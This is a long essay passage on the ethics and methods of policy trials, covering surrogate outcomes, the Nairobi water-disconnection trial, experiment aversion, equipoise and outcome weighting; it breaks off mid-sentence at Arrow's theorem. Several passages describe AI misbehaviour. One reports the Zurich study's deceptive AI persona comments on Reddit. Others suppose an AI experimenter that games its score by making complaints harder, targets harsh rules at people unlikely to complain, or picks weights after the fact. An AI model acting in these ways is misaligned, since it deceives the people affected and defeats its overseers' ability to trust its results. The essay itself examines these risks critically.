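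Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from six quarters of data, using records from three other sites to build the index. The estimate was close to the actual effect over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

The estimate is right only if assignment in the trial was random or as good as random, the early outcomes predict the later one in the same way in both datasets, and the policy affects the later outcome only through the early ones. The last condition is the most doubtful. If strict duties push people into jobs they soon leave, having a job after one year will predict less about the future of someone in programme A than it did for people in the older records. Nobody can check this within the new trial until the long-term results arrive.

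The Tennessee pre-schools would probably have broken this condition. Children who know their letters at five tend to do better at school later, so an index based on early test scores would have predicted a lasting gain. But those children usually have other advantages, such as parents who read to them, and teaching a child the alphabet does not provide these. Across nine long-running trials in development economics, surrogate estimates fell short of positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, a much milder error than getting the direction wrong.

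After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors were widely prescribing drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, improved the surrogate measure, the heartbeat, but more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

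Athey and colleagues recognise that the assumption is open to question in any single case. They want researchers to build a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term results across several studies of the same kind of programme. An AI could maintain this library, which would be most useful for familiar policies such as job training. It would offer little protection against harms from a new kind of policy that affected people's later lives in a way earlier policies had not.

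### Waiting, listening and stopping

The only sure way to learn about late effects is to keep measuring outcomes after the trial ends. Official records make this affordable. Tennessee's school records still covered 90% of the children when they reached sixth grade, and Chetty and colleagues used tax records to trace the children from Moving to Opportunity. But these records contain only what governments already collect. A government also can't wait 15 years before every decision, so it would have to be willing to reverse its early decisions, even ones that had become popular.

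An open complaints system can reveal harms that nobody thought to list in advance. It should accept complaints from anyone, including people outside the programme, and record each one in the person's own words as well as by category. Random assignment makes complaints more informative. If 40 in every 1,000 people assigned to programme A complain that officials humiliated them, compared with 15 in every 1,000 assigned to programme B, a few people who always complain are unlikely to explain the difference.

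Complaints reveal only harms that people notice and can trace to the policy. A mother in the Philippines could see that eggs or fish cost more, but she would have had little reason to connect her child's height with the payments her neighbours received. People who fear losing a benefit may also keep quiet, so the harshest programme could receive the fewest complaints. If the AI's score improved when complaints fell, it could raise that score by making it harder to complain.

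A stopping rule determines what happens once somebody notices a harm. Before the trial starts, the researchers state which results would end it, for instance an eviction rate in programme A that is clearly higher than programme B's. This prevents people who are invested in the policy from explaining the harm away. In CAST, the monitors stopped the two drugs early because patients taking them died at a higher rate.

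Checking a trial's results more often increases the risk of stopping it by mistake. If researchers test for a difference ten times as the data build up, using the 5% level each time, a harmless policy has about a 19% chance of failing at least one test. They can reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each check. But for a grave or permanent harm, it makes sense to stop on weaker evidence than they would require to call the policy a success.

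A numerical rule can only take account of outcomes that somebody records. OpenAI has therefore committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B tests look good. A government could similarly let caseworkers, or a panel of people who live under a policy, pause the policy's expansion without statistical proof of harm. They would sometimes pause a good policy, and the people it would have helped would have to wait.

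Stopping also helps less when the damage is hard to undo. OpenAI restored its earlier model in about a day. If the Philippine government had changed its programme as soon as the height measurements came in, food prices might have fallen again within months, but many of the children already stunted would have stayed short.

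## When is it permissible to experiment on a population?

Stopping a trial early limits the harm it does, but perhaps some trials should never start. In 2018 Nairobi's water company cut off the supply to some of its poorest customers as part of a randomised trial. The results caused an outcry when they came out in 2020.

The company had brought piped water to several of the city's informal settlements. Landlords got a subsidy and a loan to pay for the connection, usually one tap for a whole compound, and signed a contract that let the company disconnect them if they didn't pay. By 2018, landlords were paying less than half of what they owed. The contract allowed the company to disconnect 82% of them, but it enforced this inconsistently.

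In *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements*, Coville, Galiani and colleagues (2020) describe testing systematic enforcement with the company. They assigned 327 compounds with large debts to get a disconnection notice and exempted 996 others. Landlords got repeated warnings and could ask for a payment plan. The company then cut off 96 compounds, about three-quarters of which had tenants.

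Within a month, 41% of the landlords assigned to get a notice had made a payment, compared with 11% of landlords on streets without notices. Nine months later, a survey found no significant difference in access to water, tenants' mental well-being or opinions of the company. Coville and colleagues concluded that enforcement had worked "without incurring large social or political costs".

The data can't fully support that conclusion. The survey could not show what people went through without water, because most of the 96 compounds had theirs back by then. Only 29% of the compounds assigned to get a notice lost their water, so any lasting harm to residents of those that did would appear in the group's average at less than a third of its real size. Coville and colleagues had collected reports of illness among young children but did not analyse them. They explained that few households had young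 children, and that an effect on health was unlikely because both groups had the same access to water after nine months.

### Consent, harm and responsibility in Nairobi

An anthropologist, a historian and two community activists later interviewed people in Kayole-Soweto, one of the settlements. Their article, *When economists shut off your water* (Africa Is Country, 2023), reports that one landlord's 95-year-old grandmother and a disabled woman in his compound had to use basins as toilets. Many residents said they had stopped paying because the water ran for only a few hours a week. The critics chose which interviews to report, but these accounts cover the period the survey missed.

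Coville and colleagues asked people's permission to survey them, but relied on the landlords' contracts for permission to disconnect their water. A customer who accepts that a supplier may cut her off has not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the tenants had not signed the contracts. Tenants could have kept their water by paying the landlord's debt, but the 93% whose rent included water would then have paid for it twice.

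The main defence of the trial is that it put nobody at greater risk. The company already had a disconnection policy and, according to the researchers, planned to enforce it more widely. The trial cut off 2.9% of the compounds in the study sample. In two settlements outside the study, 8% of compounds had no service when staff came to read the meters. These figures are hard to compare because the 8% includes compounds cut off at any time in the past, while the 2.9% counts only new disconnections. New Frame, a South African publication, questioned whether the company would have disconnected many people without the study.

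This question also worried one of the two ethics boards that reviewed the trial, that of the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. According to IPA (2020), the board at first withheld approval and asked whether participants would be more likely to lose their water. The researchers wrote back that participants would not, and the board approved the trial five days after its meeting. The board therefore relied on the researchers' own account of what the company would otherwise have done.

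Several organizations shared responsibility. The company cut off the water, the World Bank helped pay for the study and employed two of its four authors, and two boards and a Kenyan government commission permitted it. Tenants who wanted to object could call the number on the notice, but it belonged to the company that was about to disconnect them. In *Structured Ethics Appendices in Social Science Papers*, the philosopher Douglas MacKay agrees with two economists that many studies raise ethical concerns that such boards are not responsible for reviewing.

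### Is it worse to test a policy than to impose it?

If the company had skipped the trial and sent notices to every landlord in arrears, many more people would have lost their water, and nobody would have asked for their consent or measured the results. Governments often impose untested policies this way. Scared Straight, for example, did harm as an ordinary programme, and the trials revealed that harm.

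In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues that health systems, schools, businesses and governments often have a duty to experiment, because they decide how people are treated and need to know the effects. In *Our aversion to A/B testing on humans is dangerous*, in Nautilus, she adds that the alternative is to rely on the intuitions of whoever is in charge.

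MacKay reaches a similar view by considering what governments owe their residents. If a government owes poor children a fair chance in life and its policies don't provide one, it may have a duty to look for better policies. His example is a trial in and around Seattle that helped families who had housing vouchers search for homes. Of the families who got help, 54% moved to areas where poor children tend to do well, compared with 14% of the others.

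Many people nevertheless dislike such trials. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each person read about a decision to give everyone policy A, to give everyone policy B, or to assign A and B at random and compare them. The table shows how many called each decision inappropriate in four of the scenarios.

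| Scenario | A for everyone | B for everyone | Randomised trial of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plans | 19% | 19% | 37% |
| Relief of extreme poverty | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12% | 28% | 32% |
| Basic income | 21% | 19% | 22% |

Meyer and colleagues tested nine topics and found significant aversion to the trial for all but basic income. In the studies where they analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy made this complaint, although that policy also involved no consent.

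*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. A trial contains both policies, so it can offend people who dislike A as well as people who dislike B. In the poverty scenario, 24% objected to one policy and 11% to the other, which add up to the 35% who objected to the trial. Dietvorst and colleagues also estimated how each person would have rated the policy they liked less. The average was 3.44 out of 5, close to the average of 3.48 for the trials. On this account, people object to the policies being tested, so a trial of two acceptable policies should draw few objections.

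Meyer's team responded by asking the same people about both policies and the trial. In five new studies, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) found in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* that 24% of 1,955 people objected to the trial but to neither policy. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation can't account for these people. Opinion was divided, though, with 44% considering the trial the worst of the three options and 37% considering it the best. Researchers still disagree about how general the aversion is. Mažar (2023) reported in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* that it isn't general, but Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that her null results might only mean that the long descriptions had made participants inattentive.

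What people say about trials may also be a poor guide to what they would choose. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways of encouraging poor households to replace old fridges. Only 39% thought a randomised trial was the most moral option. In a separate group, whose choices could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the trial. So did 67% of 75 officials and practitioners. But the options were mild (a differently worded letter or a reminder inside the fridge), and participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a selfish reason to want the data. The study also didn't ask the households themselves.

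One can consistently demand consent for a trial but not for a law. A government that imposes a policy on everyone normally claims that the policy is the best one available, and voters who disagree can punish the government. In a trial, the government admits that it doesn't know which option is best, and it gives some people what may be the worse one so that others can benefit. This is a good reason to set conditions for trials, but not to prefer an untested policy.

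### Policy equipoise

In medicine, the principle of clinical equipoise allows doctors to randomise patients between two treatments only if the expert community honestly disagrees about which is better. Otherwise, doctors would knowingly give some patients inferior care. Economists do not have a doctor's duty to the people they study, so *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (MacKay, 2018) bases a similar principle on the duties of governments.

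MacKay's principle of policy equipoise compares every policy in a trial with the best proven policy that respects people's rights and that the government could sustain if it raised and spent its money justly. Experts must either know that each policy in the trial is better than this benchmark or reasonably disagree about whether it is. Equipoise between the policies in the trial isn't enough, because they could be equally bad. For example, a trial comparing two programmes for jobseekers would fail the test if good evidence already showed that a third, affordable programme was better for them than both. Picchio argues in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics* that MacKay's version avoids the difficulties of applying the medical principle to economics.

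The researchers in Nairobi compared the trial with what customers would have got without it. MacKay, in *Enforcing Payment for Water Services*, objects that this standard is too permissive, because it allows researchers to assign people who are already badly treated to anything that is no worse. He would instead compare the trial with what the residents are owed. But he doesn't conclude that the trial was wrong. If the company couldn't keep the water running without the threat of disconnection, residents had no claim to a supply free of that threat. To settle the matter, he would want to know more about the company's finances and its alternatives.

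Equipoise is harder to apply when the people running a trial and the people in it want different things. Coville and colleagues say there was genuine equipoise because nobody knew how the costs and benefits would fall on the company, landlords and tenants. Critics in Africa Is a Country say there obviously was none, because researchers should be unsure which option is better for the research subjects, and nobody is better off without water. Both could be true. The Transfer Project's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* quotes a definition that requires "reasonable and informed stakeholders" to disagree about the best policy, but the definition doesn't specify who counts as a stakeholder.

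The jobseeker trial has the same difficulty. Before it starts, economists might be unsure whether strict duties or unconditional support is better overall, while most jobseekers are sure they want the support. Afterwards, there would no longer be equipoise about employment, but people could still disagree about whether the extra jobs were worth the lost satisfaction.

MacKay tentatively proposes that researchers in legitimate liberal democracies look to constitutions, statutes and court decisions to see what people are owed. This gives no clear result in Kenya, where the constitution includes a right to clean and safe water in adequate quantities, but the company's official policy allowed it to disconnect people who didn't pay. The approach also assumes that the institutions are fair, which critics of a trial often dispute.

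MacKay (2020) relaxes his earlier position in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*. He argues that equipoise is sufficient to justify random assignment but not always necessary. Governments may sometimes randomise even when one policy looks better, provided this is consistent with their duty to secure certain outcomes for everyone. For example, if a city can afford housing help for only half of the families who need it, a lottery gives each family an equal chance and lets the city test whether the help works.

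### Giving participants a say

Equipoise leaves the judgement to experts. In *Incorporating Ethics and Welfare into Randomized Experiments* (2021), the economist Yusuke Narita proposes a design that also takes account of what each participant wants. All participants get the same budget of artificial money to spend on their chances of getting each treatment. A treatment costs a person less if earlier evidence predicts that it will help her more. Prices adjust until demand matches the number of places, and everyone keeps some chance of getting every treatment. A computer can do the buying, using what researchers know about people's preferences.

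Suppose half of the 2,000 jobseekers prefer programme A, half prefer programme B, and each has an 80% chance of getting their choice. About 80% then get the programme they want, compared with half in an ordinary trial. The experiment still works, because chance decides who gets which programme among people with the same preference. Researchers compare A with B within each group and then average the two results. The uneven split raises the standard error of the employment gap from about 2.2 percentage points to 2.8, a modest loss of precision. When Narita simulated the design with data from a trial of protected springs in Kenya, the loss of precision was also small, and households did better on both their preferences and their predicted benefits.

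However, participants can choose only among the options the experimenter offers. In Nairobi, every landlord would presumably have spent the whole budget on being exempt from disconnection. If existing evidence predicted the same effect for all of them, they would all have had the same odds, as in an ordinary lottery. The design allocates treatments more fairly, but it can't show whether a treatment should be in the trial.

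Researchers also can't rely on individual consent when they assign a policy to a whole town. A resident who refuses to answer a survey still faces the town's new bus fares and any change in local prices. Researchers couldn't wait for everyone to agree, either. Even if each resident independently had a 99% chance of saying yes, the chance that all 1,000 residents of a small town would do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

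Researchers usually ask somebody with authority over the group instead, such as a council or a school head. The Ottawa Statement, 2012 guidelines for medical trials that randomise groups, says that such gatekeepers can give permission for the group but can't consent on behalf of its members. Researchers should still seek individual consent unless an ethics board waives it, which it may do if the trial wouldn't be feasible otherwise and the risk is minimal. An elected council's permission counts for more than a landlord's, because residents can vote the council out. Finland made participation in its basic income trial compulsory, but it did so through a special law that made parliament openly responsible. Even so, a majority can vote to experiment on a minority, especially one that depends on benefits.

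### What the law requires

American law gives participants in benefit trials little protection. The federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, normally require review by an ethics board and informed consent. But they exempt projects that a federal agency runs, funds or approves to study public benefit or service programmes, including changes to payment levels or the procedures for getting payments. The agency must list the project on a public website before it begins. The text of the exemption sets no limit on the risk to participants.

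In 1976 a federal court held that a trial in Georgia, which charged poor patients for part of their medical care, needed ethical review. The federal health department exempted such projects in 1983. A federal trial of strict job-search requirements could now go ahead without ethics board approval or anyone's consent, although other laws on benefits would still apply. State and local trials without federal backing don't qualify for the exemption, but where the Common Rule covers them, a board can waive consent if the research would otherwise be impracticable.

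The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much stricter about testing high-risk AI systems on real people. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Before such a system goes on the market, its developer can test it in real conditions only with a plan approved by a national authority, though in some countries a plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Participants must give informed consent, except in some police work, and can leave at any time. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more.

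These rules cover tests of an AI system, and it is much less clear that they cover an AI system's tests of policies. A ministry might use a system that is already on the market to assign different benefit rules to different people. The Act's general duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, would still apply, but the requirement for consent and the time limit probably would not. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of those general duties.)

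### Experiments that nobody announced

Companies already run experiments on a scale few governments could match. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them the tests are happening.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook kept 689,003 users from seeing some of their friends' emotional posts. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. After a public outcry, the journal published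 a statement of concern about the lack of consent and of any way to opt out.

The average effect was tiny, and Facebook's algorithm was already choosing which posts people saw. But the experiment tried to change people's moods, and nobody checked on users who might have been depressed. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected because the treatment was unacceptable in itself. They seem at least partly right, because users would probably also have complained if Facebook had announced that it would hide cheerful posts from everyone.

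In the second case, an AI system took part in the experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The forum did not allow undisclosed AI comments. Some of the comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. The researchers falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent.

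The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones. The researchers said that a person had checked every comment before it was posted, and that the risk of AI persuasion was important enough to justify the study. A university ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

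In both cases, a consent form that described the treatment would have weakened the experiment, because people behave differently when they know somebody is trying to influence them. An AI that tested messages or benefit rules would have the same reason to conceal what it was doing. Researchers who conceal a treatment sometimes tell participants the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data. The Zurich team did tell the moderators, but by then users had spent months confiding in and arguing with invented people.

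### When the experimenter is an AI

An AI could run far more trials than people can review. The ethics board in the Nairobi case took six weeks to approve one change to a study. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 trials one at a time would take about 115 years. A board would instead have to approve general rules, such as which outcomes the AI must monitor and how far it may cut a payment, and then inspect a sample of the trials.

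A series of trials can also burden some people unfairly even if each trial is fair. Suppose each of a million people takes part in 20 trials and has an even chance of getting the worse policy in each. About 21,000 of them will get the worse policy at least 15 times. A board that looked at each trial separately would find nothing wrong. The AI could prevent this by recording each person's assignments and improving the odds of anyone who had been unlucky, but only if it were instructed to. Even then, people who depend on public services would take part in more trials than others.

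A trial run by people usually ends, and the government then has to decide what to do and explain why. An AI that adjusts assignments as results arrive may never reach that point, and equipoise (uncertainty about which programme is better) would not last long. If the AI kept a monitoring group of 1,000 jobseekers a year on programme B, about 60 fewer of them would find work than if they had joined A. Keeping them on B might protect many thousands of others, but it would need a better justification than uncertainty. With a fixed end date, somebody would at least have to provide one.

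The experimenter's power over the subjects would also grow. A jobseeker can't easily leave a trial if the office running it also pays her rent. If complaints lowered the AI's score and it could predict who would complain, as the Zurich models guessed users' politics, it could learn to try its harshest rules on people who wouldn't. When something went wrong, the ministry could blame the developer, who could blame the ministry's choice of goal. The official who approved the system might never have seen the trial that caused the problem.

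Some people would conclude that governments should ban such systems, or at least license each one strictly. Medical regulators don't let a company test drugs on the public simply because it promises to watch for side effects, and a benefit cut can also do lasting damage. In Nairobi, two ethics boards and a government permit failed to satisfy the people affected by just two trials, so similar safeguards are unlikely to be enough for thousands. A ban would also remove the temptation to treat poor people as a convenient source of data.

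The opposing view is that ordinary safeguards are enough, because a trial should be judged by what happens to people, not by who designed it. An AI that compares two polite reminder letters is no more dangerous than the nudge units that have done this for years. It could also stop a harmful trial within hours. If a ban on AI experiments led ministers to impose untested policies on everyone, it could expose more people to bad policies than it protected. This is Meyer's argument again, and it is strong when the options are mild.

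The argument is much weaker when a trial can take away somebody's water, income or home. It therefore makes more sense to regulate trials by what people could lose than to have one rule for all AI experiments. Trials of reminder letters could go ahead under general rules, with public notice and a way to complain. A trial that could remove a necessity should need a licence from a body independent of the ministry, an end date, and a named official who can stop it and is accountable for any harm. Regulation would also have to limit the total change from the rules in force at the start, since 30 successive cuts of 1%, each too small to need a licence, would leave people with about a quarter less to live on.

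## Is it circular to judge values by outcome measures someone has chosen?

A rule that licenses any trial that could remove a necessity requires somebody to decide what a necessity is. Trial results can't make that decision. Some critics think that the same problem affects any attempt to learn what is good from experiments, for the following reasons:

1. A trial estimates what each policy does to the outcomes that somebody chose to record.
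2. If one policy does better on some outcomes and worse on others, ranking the policies also requires weights.
3. No trial result contains the weights.
4. Somebody therefore has to supply them, and different weights can produce different rankings.
5. So an AI that "learns" from trials which policy is good is partly returning the values that somebody gave it.

The jobseeker trial shows how much can depend on step 4. Suppose the AI uses this welfare function:

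score = employment share + λ × mean life satisfaction

Here λ (lambda) is the value of one point of life satisfaction, measured in employment. Programme A scores 0.56 + 6.2λ and programme B scores 0.50 + 6.6λ. The two scores are equal when 0.4λ = 0.06, which gives λ = 0.15. Programme A scores higher if λ is below 0.15, and B does if it is above.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
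| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.83 | A |
| 0.15 | 1.49 | 1.49 | Tie |
| 0.30 | 2.42 | 2.48 | B |

An extra point of satisfaction for everyone is worth as much as work for 5 more people in every 100 at λ = 0.05, and for 30 more at λ = 0.30.

The AI could use a larger trial to estimate more precisely where the ranking flips, but the trial would not help anyone decide which side of that point λ should be on. With 2,000 jobseekers, chance variation means the true tipping point could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.33. With 200,000 and the same results, the range would shrink to about 0.14 to 0.16.

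Trials are still useful. The trials of Scared Straight taught people who wanted less youth crime something important that they could not have deduced from their values. The reasoning becomes circular when somebody treats a good score as evidence that the score measures the right thing. An AI with λ set at 0.05 could report that A had beaten B by 0.87 to 0.83. That result isn't evidence that 0.05 is the right setting, because an AI with λ set at 0.30 would report, just as correctly, that B had beaten A.

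### From "is" to "ought"

Hume, in *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a passage from his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), remarked that writers on morality start with statements about what is and then slip into statements about what ought to be. For the jobseekers, the slip would look like this:

- Programme A puts 6 more people in every 100 into work than B does, and leaves average life satisfaction 0.4 points lower.
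- Therefore the government ought to choose A.

The conclusion follows only if we add another premise, such as "work for 6 more people in every 100 matters more than 0.4 points of satisfaction". That premise is about what is good, so we can't derive it from more facts about what A and B do.

An AI might try to get the premise by watching what people choose. Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this can't close Hume's gap. A jobseeker who picks B might be acting on a deep conviction, a whim, a misunderstanding or a wish to fit in, and the record of her choice would look the same in each case. Spizzirri thinks no amount of further behavioural data would resolve the ambiguity. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers could explain the programmes better and ask her again a month later. But even a stable, well-informed choice is only a fact about what she wants, and somebody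 still has to judge that governments should give people what they want.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more hopeful about language models. It argues that by imitating human arguments, they absorb the values in those arguments along with the facts, so by default their answers tend to be ethical as well as correct. An AI adviser built on such a model might not need anyone to set λ, because it would already have learned roughly how much jobs and contentment matter. This is plausible, and it could make the adviser less likely to propose a monstrous policy to raise a score. But the adviser would have learned those values from what people wrote, not from the trial. People also argue persuasively both for and against strict duties, so there may be no single λ for a model to absorb.

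Supporters of evidence-based policy, the movement that wants governments to rely on trials, usually deal with Hume's gap by having policymakers choose the goals and researchers advise only on means. Khosrowi (2018), in *Trade-offs Between Epistemic and Moral Values in Evidence-Based Policy*, argues that goals and means are harder to separate than this assumes, because trials provide better evidence on some moral questions than on others. A trial gives a reliable estimate of the average effect, which is what a government needs if it wants as many people as possible in work. A government that gives priority to the worst off needs to know who gained and who lost, and finding that out takes stronger assumptions or less precise comparisons. An AI that accepts only the most rigorous evidence will therefore serve the first government better than the second.

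### One trial, called a failure and a success

People who largely accepted the data from a recent American trial reached opposite verdicts on it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000 got $50 a month. The larger payments were worth about 40% of the average participant's household income before the trial, and at least 96% of participants answered each of the main surveys. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped pay for the trial.

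According to the January 2026 revision of the paper, the payments reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points, and recipients worked one or two hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Leisure increased more than any other use of time. Recipients did not find better jobs, and the trial was precise enough to rule out even small improvements. They spent more, mostly on everyday goods and services. They felt better about their lives in the first year, but not in the second or third.

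The first results, published in 2024, showed a smaller fall in employment, of 2 points. The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman's Nearly $40-Million Bet* called the payments a flop in its headline. A commentary in Fortune (2024) accused sceptics of contorting the data, and argued that the results would disappoint only people who think the poor should go without leisure and family time. Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* noted that some reasons for working less, such as caring for young children, could count as good outcomes. OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024) quotes the researchers on whether a basic income improves people's long-term prospects: "Our results provide support for both sides."

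Part of this disagreement was about facts. The trial began during the pandemic, when unemployment was unusually high, and some benefits may take longer than three years to appear. A companion study, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025), found that parents who got the larger payments spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely, which might matter when the children grow up. But better data would not settle whether an extra hour of leisure is good or bad. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's review of at least 122 American pilots, focuses on employment. That is a sensible choice for someone who worries that payments discourage work, but an odd one for someone who thinks the payments are meant to let people work less.

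### Choosing the outcomes afterwards

People can also reach opposite conclusions by picking different outcomes from the same trial. In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) studied a programme in Sierra Leone that gave villages grants for local projects and tried to involve women and young people in decisions. Before analysing the results, they wrote a plan specifying which outcomes would test which claims. The programme improved local facilities and some measures of economic activity, but it did not change how villages made decisions.

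They then showed that a researcher without a plan could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. The study had recorded more than 300 outcomes, so even if the programme changed nothing, about 15 would be statistically significant by chance, half favourable and half unfavourable. A researcher could have picked a few significant results and reported that the programme had strengthened village institutions, citing the fact that villages were more likely to have somebody take minutes at meetings. Or she could have picked others and reported that it had weakened them, since people were less likely to have attended a meeting about how to use a tarpaulin that the researchers had given the village. Casey and colleagues call these interpretations "equally erroneous", because the full set of outcomes supports neither.

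An AI could produce thousands of such reports, so it should publish its outcomes and weights before each trial. Otherwise it could wait for the results, then pick λ = 0.05 or λ = 0.30 to justify whichever programme it or its owners already preferred. But publishing in advance only stops people from changing the standard after they see the results. Vivalt and colleagues also registered their analyses in advance, and this did not bring their readers closer to agreeing about leisure.

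### Asking people how their lives are going

People's own ratings of their lives might already contain the right weights. If jobseekers take account of work, money, company and dignity when they answer, nobody has to choose λ. Employment then counts only as far as it makes people more satisfied, and B scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.2.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang object that the numbers on such scales show only an order. Somebody who answers 9 is more satisfied than somebody who answers 7, but the step from 7 to 9 may be larger or smaller than the step from 5 to 7. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the answers in the jobseeker trial were as follows:

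| | Answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 44% say 9, 56% say 4 | 6.2 |
| Programme B | 60% say 7, 40% say 6 | 6.6 |

Now suppose people hesitate to give very high marks, so those who say 9 are as satisfied as a 10 on an evenly spaced scale. A's mean becomes (0.44 × 10) + (0.56 × 4), or 6.64, and A wins.

Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effect of Moving to Opportunity on happiness. None of the findings held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. Wherever the data allowed, Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the scale in the same way, and each time they rejected that hypothesis.

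In *How Threatening are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik reply that such reversals usually require people to answer in implausible ways. They also show that a reversal depends on effects differing between people at the top and bottom of the scale. My made-up figures reverse easily because A's answers are far more spread out than B's.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested how much this matters. Most people in their experiments treated the steps on the scales as almost equal. The researchers then recalculated more than 40,000 published estimates. About a quarter of the well-being results from leading economics journals changed sign under some plausible respacing of the scale, and about 60% did when any respacing was allowed. Very precise estimates were much less likely to change sign. B's lead of 0.4 points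 is more than four times its standard error, so B would probably stay ahead.

However, the relative sizes of effects were sensitive to the spacing. For example, the income needed to make up for being unemployed varied widely even under plausible respacings. An AI could therefore learn from these surveys with some confidence that B leaves people more satisfied than A, but it should be much less confident about how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

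Even with a perfect scale, someone would still have to judge that satisfaction is what counts. Judged by reported well-being, the $36,000 given to each person in the guaranteed income trial helped for about a year. Yet recipients spent more and worked less for all three years, which suggests that they valued both. Bond told Medical Xpress (2019) that several measures are better than one, but that people find a single summary score seductive.

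### Adding up what people would pay

Economists often judge policies by people's choices rather than their feelings. They estimate how much each person would pay to have one policy rather than another, and add up the amounts. This puts every outcome in the same unit and lets people set their own trade-offs between work, money and free time.

By this standard the guaranteed income did reasonably well. Vivalt and colleagues calculate its marginal value of public funds, which is what recipients would pay for a policy divided by what it costs the government after any change in tax revenue. The method assumes that a dollar in cash is worth a dollar to the person who gets it. For each dollar paid out, household earnings and other income fell by about 28 cents. If the government would have taken a fifth of that in tax, the dollar costs it $1.056, and the ratio is 1/1.056, or about 0.95. Vivalt and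 colleagues also put it close to one. The fading of well-being after the first year does not change this figure, because the value of cash is assumed rather than measured.

This method favours people with more money, because they can pay more. Suppose a well-off taxpayer would pay $500 a year to have programme A, while four jobseekers would each pay at most $100 to have B. A wins by $500 to $400, even though $100 may be a week's food for a jobseeker. An analyst can correct for this by giving poorer people's dollars extra weight, and B wins if a jobseeker's dollar counts for more than 1.25 times as much as the taxpayer's. This weight serves the same purpose as λ, and somebody has to choose it. Leaving the dollars unweighted is also a choice, since it sets the weight at 1.

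People may also pay for things because they are mistaken. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a man who values smoking only because he believes it is nearly harmless. An AI could serve the preference he has or the one he would have if he knew the facts, and it can't determine from his choices which one it should serve.

### Putting it to a vote

An AI could instead let people vote on the policies, as Democratic AI did with its sharing rules. Votes count everybody equally, whatever they earn, and nobody has to put a number on satisfaction. But voting can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose there is a third programme, C, and the voters divide into three equal groups:

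| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of voters may prefer A to B, while two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. An AI that kept the winner of each vote and tested it against a new challenger would never settle on a winner. If it stopped after two votes, the order of the votes would decide the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, and starting with B against C leads to A.

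In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever counting method can avoid every problem of this kind. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

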